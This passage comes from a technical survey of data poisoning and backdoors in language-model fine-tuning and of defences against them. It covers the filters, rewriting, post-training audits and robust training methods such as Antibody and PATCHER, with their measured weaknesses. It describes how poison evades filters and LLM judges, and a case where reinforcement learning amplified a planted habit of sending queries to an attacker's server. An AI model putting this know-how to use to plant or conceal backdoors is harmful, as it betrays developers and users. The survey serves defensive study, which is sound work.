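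The two studies probably disagree because the preference data was more relevant to one backdoor than to the other. Both used comparisons from Anthropic that reward safe answers. In the earlier study, the backdoor made models comply with harmful requests, so training models to refuse could carry over to requests containing the trigger. The later study's backdoor involved shell commands, which have little to do with refusal.

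Reinforcement learning that rewards success at a task seems to have little effect on a backdoor that never appears during training. After supervised fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues rewarded their agents for fixing software problems, and the attack success rate changed by no more than two percentage points in any of the six main comparisons. In a second test, with the trigger near the start of the agent's work, the rate rose from 6% to 12% in one model and from 34% to 42% in another. Each test had only 100 inputs, so the smaller changes mean little.

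A backdoor that helps the model earn reward is more dangerous. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a weak tendency to send questions to an attacker's server, which returned correct answers. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 contacted the server in at most 0.2% of cases. Afterwards, they contacted it on about 98% or more of training questions, and on roughly 20% and 13%, respectively, of questions from unfamiliar datasets. The team had not altered the reinforcement-learning data or the reward. Training reinforced the tendency because the server's answers scored better than the models' own attempts.

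The server could also influence the models. When its replies to Qwen included a product recommendation, the brand's share of mentions on separate test questions rose from 7% to 68%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the recommendation but still sent questions to the server.

This attack failed when the initial poisoning was weaker. It also needs a training environment with open internet access, so blocking or logging outside connections would be a sensible precaution. General safety tools did poorly at detecting the attack in transcripts. One standard filter flagged 13 of 409 sampled outputs, but none of the 13 was a call to the server, and only one of 22 flags from a language-model auditor was correct.

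### Defences applied at a different stage

If ordinary training can't be relied on, a developer might add a defence before or after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues ran five tests that paired an attack at one stage with a defence designed for another, on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters:

| Attack | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor planted by poisoned fine-tuning data | Pruning weights linked to harmful answers | Success fell from 84% to 44% in one model; no improvement in the other four |
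| The same backdoor | Moving adapter weights back towards the model's safety training | Success fell in four of five models, at best from 62% to 36% among those where it had been high |
| Poisoned adapter for merging | The same adjustment of adapter weights | Success fell by at most 4 percentage points, from about 90–96% |
| Backdoor planted by poisoned fine-tuning data | Detecting triggered inputs from the model's outputs | At most 2% detected with a 5% false-alarm rate |
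| Backdoor in the token embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) | Three ways of hardening the model beforehand | Success of at least 98% in all nine combinations |

Pruning sometimes made models less safe. In the base version of Llama-3B, it raised attack success from 64% to 98% and compliance with harmful requests that had no trigger from 4% to 88%. Retraining on 50 examples of refusal also had mixed results. It cut attack success from 56% to 6% in the instruction-tuned Qwen-4B, but the rate rose slightly in the other four models.

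Even that one success is hard to interpret, because the same attack on the same Qwen model started at 56% in the retraining test but at only 4% and 8% in the first two tests in the table. When runs differ this much and each test uses only 50 harmful prompts, a before-and-after result from a single model is weak evidence that a defence works.

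## Can poisoned examples be found or neutralised before training?

Filters can find many poisoned examples before training, especially openly harmful text and backdoors that attach the same odd text to every answer. They do much worse when the poison is fluent and its answers look ordinary. Rewriting the whole dataset with another language model doesn't require identifying the poison, but in the main test of this idea, about 31% of backdoor attempts still succeeded. A developer therefore also needs to check the model after training.

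### Text that a language model finds improbable

A rare word dropped into a sentence makes the sentence harder to predict. A perplexity filter flags words as likely triggers if removing them makes the rest of the text much more predictable. ONION, a well-known filter of this kind, cleans prompts sent to a finished model, but the same signal can be used to screen training data.

In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared ONION with three methods that filter the training data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four question-answering datasets, with 10% of the examples poisoned. Three of the four attacks inserted words or a sentence, and the fourth rewrote the question in a distinctive prose style.

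| Method | Signal | Attack success, inserted triggers | Attack success, style trigger | Change in clean accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 50–99% | 99–100% | – |
| ONION | Improbable words | 1–97% | 93–99% | −25 to −8 |
| CUBE | Clusters of representations | 0% | 0% | −5 to +1 |
| GraCeFul | Clusters of gradients | 0–0.3% | 0% | −8 to +2 |
| GradSentry | Spread of each gradient | 0% | 0% | −2 to +1 |

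ONION cut the success rate below 20% in only four of the 12 tests with inserted triggers. It barely affected the style trigger, which contains no single out-of-place word. It also deleted words that the model needed, which probably explains the large loss of accuracy.

### Outliers in internal representations

Other filters ignore how the text reads and look at the model's representation of it, meaning its activations at one layer. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed this procedure for image classifiers:

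1. Train a model on the untrusted data and record the representation R(x) of every example x.
2. For each label, calculate the average representation and subtract it from each example's own. This centres the data.
3. Find the top singular direction v, which is the direction of length 1 along which the centred representations vary most.
4. Give each example the score ((R(x) − average) · v)², its squared projection onto that direction.
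5. Drop the examples with the highest scores and retrain from scratch on the rest. The number to drop is 1.5 times the most poisoned examples the defender expects.

For example, suppose each representation has two numbers and v is (1, 0). After centring, a clean example at (1, 2) scores 1, and a poisoned one at (8, 1) scores 64.

The method works because a trigger predicts the attacker's label so reliably that training amplifies the trigger's signal in the network. The poisoned images stood out only in the later layers of the trained network, not in the raw data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with 5,000 per label, 250 poisoned images could make a model misclassify about 90% of test images that carried the trigger. After filtering and retraining, the error rate on those images was within one percentage point of an unpoisoned model's.

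The signal vanishes when the poison adds less variation than the clean data already has. Let ε be the poisoned share of a label's examples, and Δ the distance between the average poisoned and average clean representations. The poison adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two averages. If clean reviews vary more than this in some other direction, such as length or subject, the top direction follows that difference instead and the scores reveal little about the poison. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups almost completely if

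Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and they did not try to find the smallest constant that would work.

If 2% of the reviews labelled "positive" are poisoned, for example 100 out of 5,000, the formula requires a gap of about 17σ. With the same 100 among 500,000, the required gap is about 173σ. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor needs a roughly constant number of poisoned examples, so a larger dataset can make the poison harder to detect without making it much less effective.

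Fluent and clean-label poison should also weaken the signal by reducing Δ. In the original experiments, the poisoned images came from a different class, so a plane labelled as a bird differed from real birds in more than its trigger. A clean-label example lacks that extra difference. Instruction data is also harder to group because free-text answers have no fixed labels.

The settings also matter a lot. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested 28 configurations against nine attacks on models of computer code. No configuration was best in every case. In two-thirds of cases, the best configuration was not the usual one, and it lowered attack success by 42 percentage points more on average. In one case, attack success was 100% with the usual settings and 4% with better ones. However, the team identified the best settings by retraining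 the model and running the attack, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

A defender must also guess how much data to remove. Le and colleagues removed a fixed 10% or 15%. If only 1% of the data is poisoned, at least nine in ten of the examples removed at the 10% setting are clean.

Activation clustering sorts the same representations into groups and looks for one that might consist of poisoned examples. CUBE, a related method, caught every poisoned example on one dataset in the *GradSentry* comparison, but its scores imply that it discarded nearly 30% of the data to remove the 10% that was poisoned.

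### Unusual gradients

A gradient filter measures how training on each example would change the model. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, reasoned that a backdoor is a simple rule linking many different inputs to one output, and that models learn it differently from ordinary question answering. Their method, GraCeFul, calculates each example's gradient at the model's output layer, compresses it to 32 numbers, sorts the examples into two clusters and discards the smaller one. This avoids training on the poisoned data first, but it relies on the poisoned examples being a minority and forming their own cluster.

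GradSentry scores each example separately instead. It breaks the gradient into independent directions and takes the strengths of the 16 strongest, s₁ to s₁₆. With pⱼ as each strength's share of their total, the score is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

The score is 0 if one direction has all the strength and 1 if all 16 are equal. Zhao and colleagues found higher scores for poisoned examples. They argue that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model has already learned, while a poisoned one must also create the link between trigger and answer, which spreads the gradient over more directions. The filter sets its threshold at the low point between the two peaks in the distribution of scores, or at 0.7 if it doesn't find two clear peaks.

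GradSentry caught all the poisoned examples in every test. It takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a 7-billion-parameter model, so an instruction dataset of 52,000 examples would take 17 to 43 minutes. On the dataset where CUBE discarded nearly 30% of the examples, GradSentry discarded about 18%. GraCeFul discarded no clean examples there but missed about a tenth of the poisoned ones, and the attack still failed. A filter's catch rate therefore doesn't fully predict how well it protects the model. Le and colleagues found the same for spectral signatures.

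The filters are probably less effective than these results suggest. All four attacks added the same misleading sentence and link to the end of the answer, so a simple search for repeated text would also have found the poison. The tests don't show whether gradients would reveal a poisoned answer that looked like a clean one.

Some fluent poisoned examples have got past filters in tests. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on a model's attitudes that largely survived spectral signatures, activation clustering, paraphrasing and language-model judges that had been told how the attack worked, although similar judges caught all the poison from several older attacks. Most of the tests used entirely poisoned datasets, so spectral signatures and activation clustering, which look for outliers, had no clean majority to compare against. The judges' failure is stronger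 evidence because a judge can assess the content of each example on its own.

### Quality scores and content moderation

Many developers already filter their data for reasons other than poisoning. Quality selection keeps examples that a scoring model rates highly, and content moderation removes harmful ones. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these steps also remove poison that weakens safety training.

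The team mixed 100 poisoned examples with 1,900 clean ones, removed up to 90% of the mixture by quality score, and fine-tuned three models on the rest. A language model then rated their answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). In a separate moderation test, the classifier LlamaGuard checked the poisoned examples. The harmfulness ratings below are for Llama-3-8B, which scored 1.28 before fine-tuning.

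| Kind of poison | Left after removing 30% of the data | Left after removing 90% | Flagged by LlamaGuard | Harmfulness, unfiltered → 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 2.74 → 1.73 |
| Openly harmful | 6% | 0% | 87% | 4.64 → 1.69 |
| Benign-looking (two sets) | 83–88% | 32–39% | 0% | 2.74–3.03 → 1.67–1.94 |
| Harmful, but disguised | 100% | 91% | 7% | 3.94 → 4.01 |

Quality selection removed most of the openly harmful poison even at moderate settings, but light filtering was not enough. Removing 10% of the data left 30 of the 100 openly harmful examples, and the harmfulness rating was still 4.28.

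Most of the benign-looking poison stayed in the data after filtering, but it did little damage in these mixtures. Without filtering, it raised the three models' ratings by at most 0.33 points over clean fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the clean data alone raised Llama-3's rating by about 1.5 points, another case of safety drift without an attacker.

Disguised poison is the serious problem because strict selection can concentrate it. After the filter removed 90% of the data, 91 of the 200 remaining examples were poisoned, up from 5% of the data to about 46%. This raised Llama-2-7B's harmfulness rating from 2.55 to 3.30. Strict selection for quality is therefore not a safety measure, and the examples that remain need a separate check.

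### Rewriting the data before training

A developer who can't tell which examples are poisoned can rewrite all of them. Rewording the prompts may remove the trigger, and replacing harmful content in the answers leaves the model with no harmful answer to associate with the trigger.

Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, give the rewriting model harmless text as a guide. For each training example, their method finds the three most similar passages in a trusted dataset and passes them to the rewriter with an instruction to remove malicious content. The developer trains only on the rewritten text. The rewriter was an 8-billion-parameter model modified to rarely refuse, presumably because a model that refused harmful text couldn't rewrite it.

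The paper includes a proof that the safe passages help. It treats the rewriter as being in either a benign or a malicious state, and applies Bayes' rule:

odds of benign, with passages = (P(passages | benign) / P(passages | malicious)) × odds of benign, without passages

The passages come from a benign dataset, so the proof takes the ratio in brackets to be above 1, and the odds must rise. This nearly assumes the conclusion, and it doesn't show how much the passages help. The experiments are more informative. They cover five backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, and a separate attack with harmful examples but no trigger:

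| Model | Backdoors: no defence / paraphrase / rewriting with safe passages | No trigger: no defence / paraphrase / rewriting with safe passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 77% / 50% / 31% | 57% / 58% / 26% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69% / 38% / 30% | 71% / 58% / 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% / 29% / 17% | 76% / 59% / 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% / 47% / 45% | 72% / 73% / 33% |

On average, backdoor success fell from 74.6% to 30.7%. Plain paraphrasing alone lowered it to 41.0%, so most of the benefit came from rewriting of any kind. Paraphrasing did much less against poison without a trigger, and nothing on the Llama models, probably because a paraphrase can disturb a trigger but keeps the harmful meaning. Against the attack in *Phantom Transfer* on GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing cut the success rate from 78% to 24% for one target but raised it from 36% to 52% for another.

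The backdoor tests were unusually harsh, because half of the 800 training examples were poisoned. A rewriter that missed a quarter of the 400 poisoned examples would leave 100, which is often enough for a backdoor. Rewriting might work better when fewer examples are poisoned, but Halloran and Bhatt did not vary the poisoned share. They also counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, so some of the remaining 30.7% may be harmless answers.

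Rewriting increased the total time for one experiment from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. To check whether it harmed data quality, the team rewrote a clean instruction set and fine-tuned the same four models on both versions. Average scores on seven standard tests stayed level for one model and rose by 0.4% to 2.4% for the others. These tests mostly cover general knowledge and reasoning, so they don't measure whether the rewritten data still teaches what the developer wanted. The rewriter had instructions to keep its text terse, so the hotel company's assistant might lose the house style or some details of the cancellation policy. Comparing a sample of rewritten examples with the originals is a sensible precaution.

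### Finding the poisoned task after training

If poison gets past the filters, a developer can still audit the finished model. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) presents an audit for the kind of attack in the *PoisonForge* benchmark, where a model inserts content chosen by the attacker whenever it performs a certain task. These attacks have no trigger to search for, and an existing scanner that tries to reconstruct triggers flagged none of the 18 such models it was tested on.

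The audit needs the original base model, the fine-tuned model and a list of candidate tasks with sample prompts. It doesn't need the training data or either model's weights. The first stage looks for the tasks that fine-tuning changed most. The base model writes up to 64 tokens in answer to each prompt, and both models then read this same text. At every position, the audit compares their probabilities for the next token, p and q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

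JS = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. JS is zero when the two models agree exactly. The audit averages JS over all positions and prompts for a task, and passes the three highest-scoring tasks to the second stage. It can do this with just the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position and the combined probability of all the others.

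Harmless fine-tuning changes these probabilities too, so the second stage examines what the models write. It collects 90 answers per task from each of the two models, fine-tuned and base. It then searches the fine-tuned model's answers for recurring words or short phrases that contain something absent from both the base model's answers and the prompts. The audit reports poisoning if one of these appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers. One poisoned model used "Guatemala" in 87% of its short poems.

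Sun and colleagues tested the audit on 216 poisoned models, 108 based on Llama-3.1-8B and 108 on Qwen2.5-7B. It named the correct task for 56 of the Llama models and 61 of the Qwen models. Many of the misses involved weak attacks. Among the 53 Llama models that inserted the content in at least 60% of answers, it named the correct task for 45. The audit also flagged one of 30 clean models, because fine-tuning had taught that model to use the phrase "make sure" when summarising dialogue.

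Both stages are necessary. Without the first, searching all 141 candidate tasks for recurring phrases flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and identified the right task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned Llama models. Access to the models' internal states helped only when the auditor also had clean fine-tuned models for comparison.

The audit depends heavily on its list of tasks. With the poisoned task removed from the list, it passed 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. It was also less accurate when the harmless training data covered more of the listed tasks. With 20 such tasks, it gave the correct answer for 8 of 12 models, but with 40 or 100, it was correct for at most two. Passing ten tasks to the second stage instead of three brought the number of correct answers back to eight, but generating answers took 3.3 times as much compute. A longer shortlist can also cause more false alarms, and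 in the main experiment it flagged three of eight clean models.

Attackers who know how the audit works can sometimes evade it, and it isn't designed for backdoors that have no effect on ordinary prompts. When it flags possible poisoning, the developer can search the training data for the suspicious phrases it lists. The list often includes only part of the planted content, but even a fragment could lead to examples that the original filters missed.

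## Which training algorithms limit what poison can do?

Several training algorithms limit particular kinds of poison, but none has worked against all of them. Older ones drop examples that look suspicious during training, or cap how far any single example can move the model. Both tend to reduce what the model learns from rare, legitimate examples too. Newer ones for language models mostly try to keep the model refusing harmful requests. They do well in their developers' main tests but much worse when the harmless part of the data consists of general instructions, which many customers would upload.

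### Dropping the examples with the highest loss

The algorithms in this section limit poison's influence during training, rather than filtering the data beforehand. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides such defences into those that select reliable examples and those that reduce poison's effect on the weight updates.

Trimmed-loss training is the simplest way to select examples. Shen and Sanghavi (2019), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, repeat two steps:

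1. Calculate every example's loss under the current model and keep the share α with the lowest losses.
2. Train on those examples only, then return to step 1.

The algorithm is looking for the weights θ and the subset S, containing a share α of the data, that together minimise

sum of loss(example, θ) over the examples in S

Each round requires one extra pass over the whole dataset to calculate the losses. The developer has to guess how much of the data is poisoned, and the method works only if poisoned examples have higher losses than clean ones.

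Suppose a simple model predicts a hotel's typical score out of 10 as a single number, and its loss is the squared error. Four guests give the hotel 8, and a competitor plants a 3. Trained on all five scores, the model predicts their average, 7, so the losses are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16. The algorithm drops the 3, which has the largest loss, and retrains. The model then predicts 8, the average of the guests' scores.

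Suppose instead that the 3 is honest, from a wheelchair user who couldn't get into the restaurant, and the poisoned score is a 10 from the hotel's owner. The six scores average 7.5. The 8s each have a loss of 0.25, the 10 has 6.25 and the 3 has 20.25, so the algorithm drops the 3. Retraining gives 8.4, and another round changes nothing. The honest average is 7, so trimming is off by 1.4, while training on all six scores would have been off by only 0.5. An instruction dataset has many honest but unusual examples that trimming could drop in the same way, such as the few in a minority language.

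Trimming can also keep the poisoned examples that create a backdoor. A model easily learns that a trigger always leads to the same output, so its loss on poisoned examples may soon fall below its loss on clean ones. But Shen and Sanghavi reported success against backdoors in image classifiers, where poisoned examples still had high losses early in training. How well trimming works therefore depends on the attack and on when the algorithm selects its examples.

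### SEVER: dropping examples that pull the same way

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, look at the direction in which each example pulls the model, as well as the strength of the pull. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Train the model until it settles.
2. Calculate each example's gradient and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction v along which these centred gradients vary most.
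4. Score each example by (centred gradient · v)², remove high scorers and retrain. Stop when no examples stand out.

This is the scoring rule of spectral signatures, applied to gradients instead of internal representations. In the one-number hotel model, each score is exactly four times the loss, so SEVER makes the same choices as trimming, including the mistake. SEVER and trimming differ when a model has many weights. SEVER can catch a group of poisoned examples with moderate losses if their gradients all point in one direction, and it may spare an unusual but clean example whose gradient points in a different direction from the others.

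In a test on a spam classifier with 1% of the training data poisoned, SEVER's error rate was 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other defences and 3% without poison. SEVER also guarantees that, if the gradients from honest data don't vary too much in any direction, the final model is close to a point where training on honest data would no longer change it. That helps against untargeted poisoning, but a backdoored model can also be close to such a point because it already does well on honest data.

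SEVER's compute and memory requirements are also a problem for language models, because it retrains after every removal and needs a gradient for every example. For one 4096 by 4096 matrix with a rank-16 adapter, the gradients of 52,000 examples would take up about 27 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and a model has many such matrices. A developer would have to compress the gradients, as gradient filters do.

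### Anti-backdoor learning: isolating what the model learns too fast

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) reverses the assumption behind trimming and distrusts examples with unusually low losses. It assumes that a model learns the link between trigger and output faster than it learns the ordinary task. For the first part of training, the algorithm replaces each example's loss ℓ with

sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ

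where γ is a threshold the developer picks. With γ at 0.5, an example with a loss of 0.6 trains the model as usual. One with a loss of 0.1 has its sign reversed, so the update pushes its loss back up. Ordinary examples hover around the threshold, while backdoored ones keep dropping below it because the shortcut is so easy to relearn. The algorithm then isolates the examples with the lowest losses and continues training on

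average loss on the remaining examples − average loss on the isolated examples

The minus sign makes the model worse at whatever the isolated examples taught it. In image classifiers, isolating only 1% of the data could remove a backdoor planted by poisoning 10% of it, because a sample of the triggered examples is enough to break the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. The method needs no trusted data and takes roughly one normal training run.

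The first stage fails if the model learns the poison slowly. It can also isolate clean examples that happen to be easy. An instruction dataset may contain hundreds of near-identical refusals with very low losses, and raising the loss on those could damage the model's safety training. In the second stage, the loss can rise without limit, so training for too long may ruin the model's other abilities.

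Trimming and anti-backdoor learning discard opposite ends of the same ranking. A developer who doesn't know what kind of poison to expect has no obvious way to choose between them.

### Capping each example's influence

Differentially private training doesn't try to identify poison at all. The standard algorithm, from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016), shortens any gradient longer than a limit C and then adds random noise. For example i with gradient gᵢ, in a batch of B examples with learning rate η, it computes

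clipped gᵢ = gᵢ × min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖)

θ ← θ − (η / B) × (sum of clipped gradients + noise)

Suppose the clipping threshold C is 1, an honest example's gradient has length 0.8, and a poisoned example's gradient has length 20. Clipping shortens the poisoned gradient to length 1 and leaves the honest one unchanged, so the poisoned gradient goes from 25 times as long as the honest one to 1.25 times as long.

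The cap applies to each example, so a hundred poisoned examples that pull in the same direction still add up. The privacy guarantee also weakens with each one. If the privacy parameter is ε (and δ is zero), changing k training examples can multiply the probability of any result by at most exp(kε). With ε at 1, a backdoor that would otherwise have a 1% chance of appearing could have at most a 2.7% chance after one poisoned example and a 55% chance after four. At five, the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing, and backdoors in fine-tuning usually take tens of examples.

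Private training can protect against poisoning better in practice than its formal guarantee implies. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) found that it weakened several attacks even with settings that gave no meaningful privacy. The paper attributes this partly to poisoned gradients being longer than clean ones, so clipping shrinks them more. Clipping would presumably have less effect on poison made to resemble honest data.

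The noise lowers accuracy. On handwritten digits, Abadi and colleagues' classifier was right 98.3% of the time without differential privacy, 97% at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) found that starting from a large pre-trained model makes this drop much smaller, which is encouraging for fine-tuning. But *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) found that accuracy drops most for under-represented groups. Their data often produces long gradients because the model hasn't learned it well, and clipping shortens those too. The wheelchair user's score would still have some influence, which is better than being dropped.

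### Regularisers for language models

A regulariser adds a penalty to the loss to discourage some property of the model. CROW, which Min, Pham and colleagues introduced in *CROW* (2024), penalises abrupt changes between one layer and the next. They observed that activations change fairly smoothly from layer to layer in a clean model, and that a trigger disrupts this in a backdoored one. Starting from a suspect model and a small set of clean examples, each update does the following:

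1. Run a clean example and measure the inconsistency, which is the average over layers of 1 − cos(h, h′), where h and h′ are the activations at neighbouring layers.
2. Shift the numbers that represent the input slightly, in the direction that raises the inconsistency most. This stands in for the unknown trigger.
3. Change the weights to lower the ordinary loss on the clean example plus a multiple of the inconsistency on the shifted one.

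CROW penalizes differences between the activations of consecutive layers. If one layer's activation is (1, 0) and the next is (0.8, 0.6), their cosine similarity is 0.8, so that pair adds 0.2 to the penalty. With about 100 clean examples and a few minutes on one processor, CROW greatly reduced backdoors for sentiment, refusal and code in models of 7 to 13 billion parameters.

CROW did much worse in an independent test. Huo and colleagues compared it with LoRA-Patch and found that it barely weakened backdoors that switch off refusal. The model and attacks differed from those in the original paper, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, CROW's penalty encourages smoothness, and a model can satisfy it while complying with a harmful request.

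Li and colleagues reran three other defences that constrain fine-tuning. One of them, Obliviate, is for base models that already contain a backdoor. It strengthens some neurons and restrains attention to weaken the trigger's effect. On poisoned versions of RoBERTa, it cut attack success from 100% to between 4% and 43% when the trainable part was a small add-on module. With LoRA, attack success fell to 10% in the best case and did not improve in the worst.

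SaLoRA restricts LoRA updates to directions at right angles to those that seem to matter for safety. When 5% of 5,000 training examples were openly harmful, SaLoRA reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded only from 96% to 84% in Llama-3B and from 94% to 88% in Qwen-4B. It did better when the training data was harmless. Llama-3B then refused 99% of harmful requests, compared with 95% after ordinary LoRA.

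Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and training on safety examples, with a penalty for moving far from the weights at the previous switch. With 200 harmful examples mixed into 2,000 film reviews, it lowered the rate of harmful answers by 5.5 to 12.5 percentage points across five models. The largest reduction was from 90% to 77.5%. In the survey's table, accuracy on the reviews was 53% to 55% with or without Lisa, on a task with two possible answers. The survey describes this as preserved accuracy, but the models had barely learned the task, so these results can't show whether Lisa interferes with learning it.

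### Antibody: making harmful examples count for less

A fine-tuning service can prepare its model before customers upload data, and it controls the training that follows. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) defends the model at both stages. The defence assumes that the provider has a set of harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer.

During the preparation stage, Antibody teaches refusals while flattening the loss around the harmful answers. It defines sharpness as

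loss on harmful answers at θ − lowest such loss within a distance ρ of θ

This is the most that a small change in the weights could help the model give harmful answers. If it is close to zero, a harmful example has a short gradient and teaches the model little at first. The algorithm estimates the lowest nearby loss with a single step. Each update then follows

gradient of the refusal loss + λ × gradient of the sharpness

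where λ changes at every step. It is zero if learning to refuse already reduces the sharpness enough, and otherwise just large enough to make up the difference. An earlier defence, Booster, uses the same update with a fixed λ. Antibody also simulates a small harmful update and trains the shifted model to keep refusing.

When the customer's data arrives, Antibody compares how likely the model finds the customer's answer and a stock refusal:

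r = log(probability of the customer's answer / probability of a refusal)

weight = exp(r) / sum of exp(r) over the batch

Suppose a batch has two harmless examples with r = 2 and a harmful one with r = −1. The harmless examples get weights of about 0.488 each and the harmful one about 0.024, instead of a third each. The algorithm recalculates the weights at every step. This weighting has a milder version of the problem with trimming, because an honest example whose answer the model assigns a low probability also gets a low weight.

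Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA on datasets in which 20% of the examples were harmful. A moderation model then judged the answers to 699 harmful requests. These are the percentages it flagged:

| Customer's task | Ordinary training | Lisa | Booster | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 36.3 | 22.9 | 14.3 | 1.5 |
| News topics | 34.6 | 20.9 | 15.9 | 1.2 |
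| School maths | 23.9 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 1.2 |
| General instructions | 39.5 | 11.4 | 36.9 | 24.2 |

Antibody was clearly best on the three narrow tasks. On maths, the rate of harmful answers stayed between 0.9% and 1.3% as the harmful share of the training data rose from zero to 25%, and accuracy was higher than after ordinary training (15% against 11%). The rate on maths stayed below 1% for Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. But on general instructions, the task closest to what an assistant does, nearly a quarter of answers were harmful after Antibody training, and Lisa did much better. The team ran that test only once per method.

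Each part of the defence contributed. On maths, flattening alone cut the rate from 23.9% to 13.0%, reweighting brought it to 4.4%, and the simulated harmful update brought it to 1.2%. Preparation took 5.8 hours instead of one, but the provider does it only once. Fine-tuning, which is repeated for every customer, took 28 minutes instead of 16.

The theory behind Antibody assumes that harmless examples are too dissimilar from harmful requests to affect the model's refusals. Safety drift after harmless fine-tuning shows that this isn't always true. The weighting also relies on the model recognising an answer as something to refuse, so it would probably give full weight to a poisoned example that praises a brand, which the model is unlikely to refuse.

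Nguyen and colleagues report that Antibody fails at high learning rates, so a service that uses it should cap the learning rate. They also tried 100 harmful examples from an unfamiliar dataset, and most still had low scores. They reported only the scores for this test, not how often the resulting model gave harmful answers, and they didn't test an attacker who knew about the weighting.

### PATCHER: training against a simulated attack

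Someone who downloads an open model can ignore any rule about how to fine-tune it. PATCHER, from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), is designed for this case, although a service could also use it to prepare a model. It changes the model before release by alternating between attack and defence:

1. Copy the current model, with weights θ, and train the copy on harmful answers for 300 steps.
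2. Record the attack vector δ, which is the copy's weights minus θ.
3. Discard the copy. Train the original on refusals for 1,000 steps, using the loss ½ × loss(θ + δ) + ½ × loss(θ).
4. Repeat the whole cycle 15 times.

The first half of the loss trains the model to keep refusing after someone has shifted its weights by δ, and the second half trains it to refuse without that shift. Earlier methods simulated a short attack, often a single step, or recalculated a longer one for every defensive update. Reusing δ makes it practical to simulate a long attack.

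The paper supports this with a bound on how far PATCHER's gradient may be from the ideal one, relative to the ideal gradient's size:

error ≤ η × (M₋ × T_test + M₊ × G × (T_test − T_train)) + smaller terms

T_train and T_test are the lengths of the simulated and real attacks, and η is the learning rate. M₋ and M₊ bound how quickly the gradients of the harmful-answer loss and the refusal loss can change as the weights move, and G bounds the size of the first gradient relative to the second. A longer simulated attack shrinks the second term, and reusing δ adds only to the smaller terms. But the first term remains even if the lengths match. The proof also assumes that the simulated attacker has the same data and learning rate as the real one, which a defender can't arrange.

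In the main test, an attacker fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 51% with ordinary safety training and 21% with PATCHER. For Llama3-8B, the averages were 77% and 46%. The defence was weaker when the attacker used different harmful data. With one unfamiliar dataset, PATCHER reduced the success rate on one set of requests only from 76% to 71%.

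The size of the improvement also depends on which model judges the answers. The main results use Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the judge and show a 59% reduction. PATCHER also ranked first among the methods compared when four other language models judged the answers, but the reductions were only 22% to 27%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, the average fell from 22% without PATCHER to 17% with it. The paper doesn't explain the gap. Qwen3-Max isn't obviously wrong, because a student who labelled 200 of the answers agreed with 42 of the 54 it had flagged in that sample.

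The team also tested attackers who changed their approach. These are average success rates in per cent:

| What changed | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (main test) | 51.1 | 20.9 |
| Harmless data is general instructions, not maths | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Harmless data is coding instructions | 48.7 | 36.2 |
| Higher learning rate | 79.9 | 64.4 |
| Different optimiser | 55.7 | 44.9 |
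| LoRA with a higher learning rate (two ranks) | 67.5 and 73.9 | 61.0 and 63.3 |
| Preference tuning before fine-tuning (two versions) | 46.8 and 40.7 | 44.6 and 42.1 |

PATCHER lost most of its advantage on general instruction data, as Antibody had. The PATCHER paper suggests that this data may interfere more with the safety training because it resembles harmful requests and answers more than maths problems do. This is a serious weakness in both defences, because an attacker wouldn't need any special technique to exploit it.

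PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training. A version that runs the attack and defence at the same time on separate processors took 1.55 times as long but needed 2.6 times the memory, with similar results in most tests.

### Other methods for instructions and preferences

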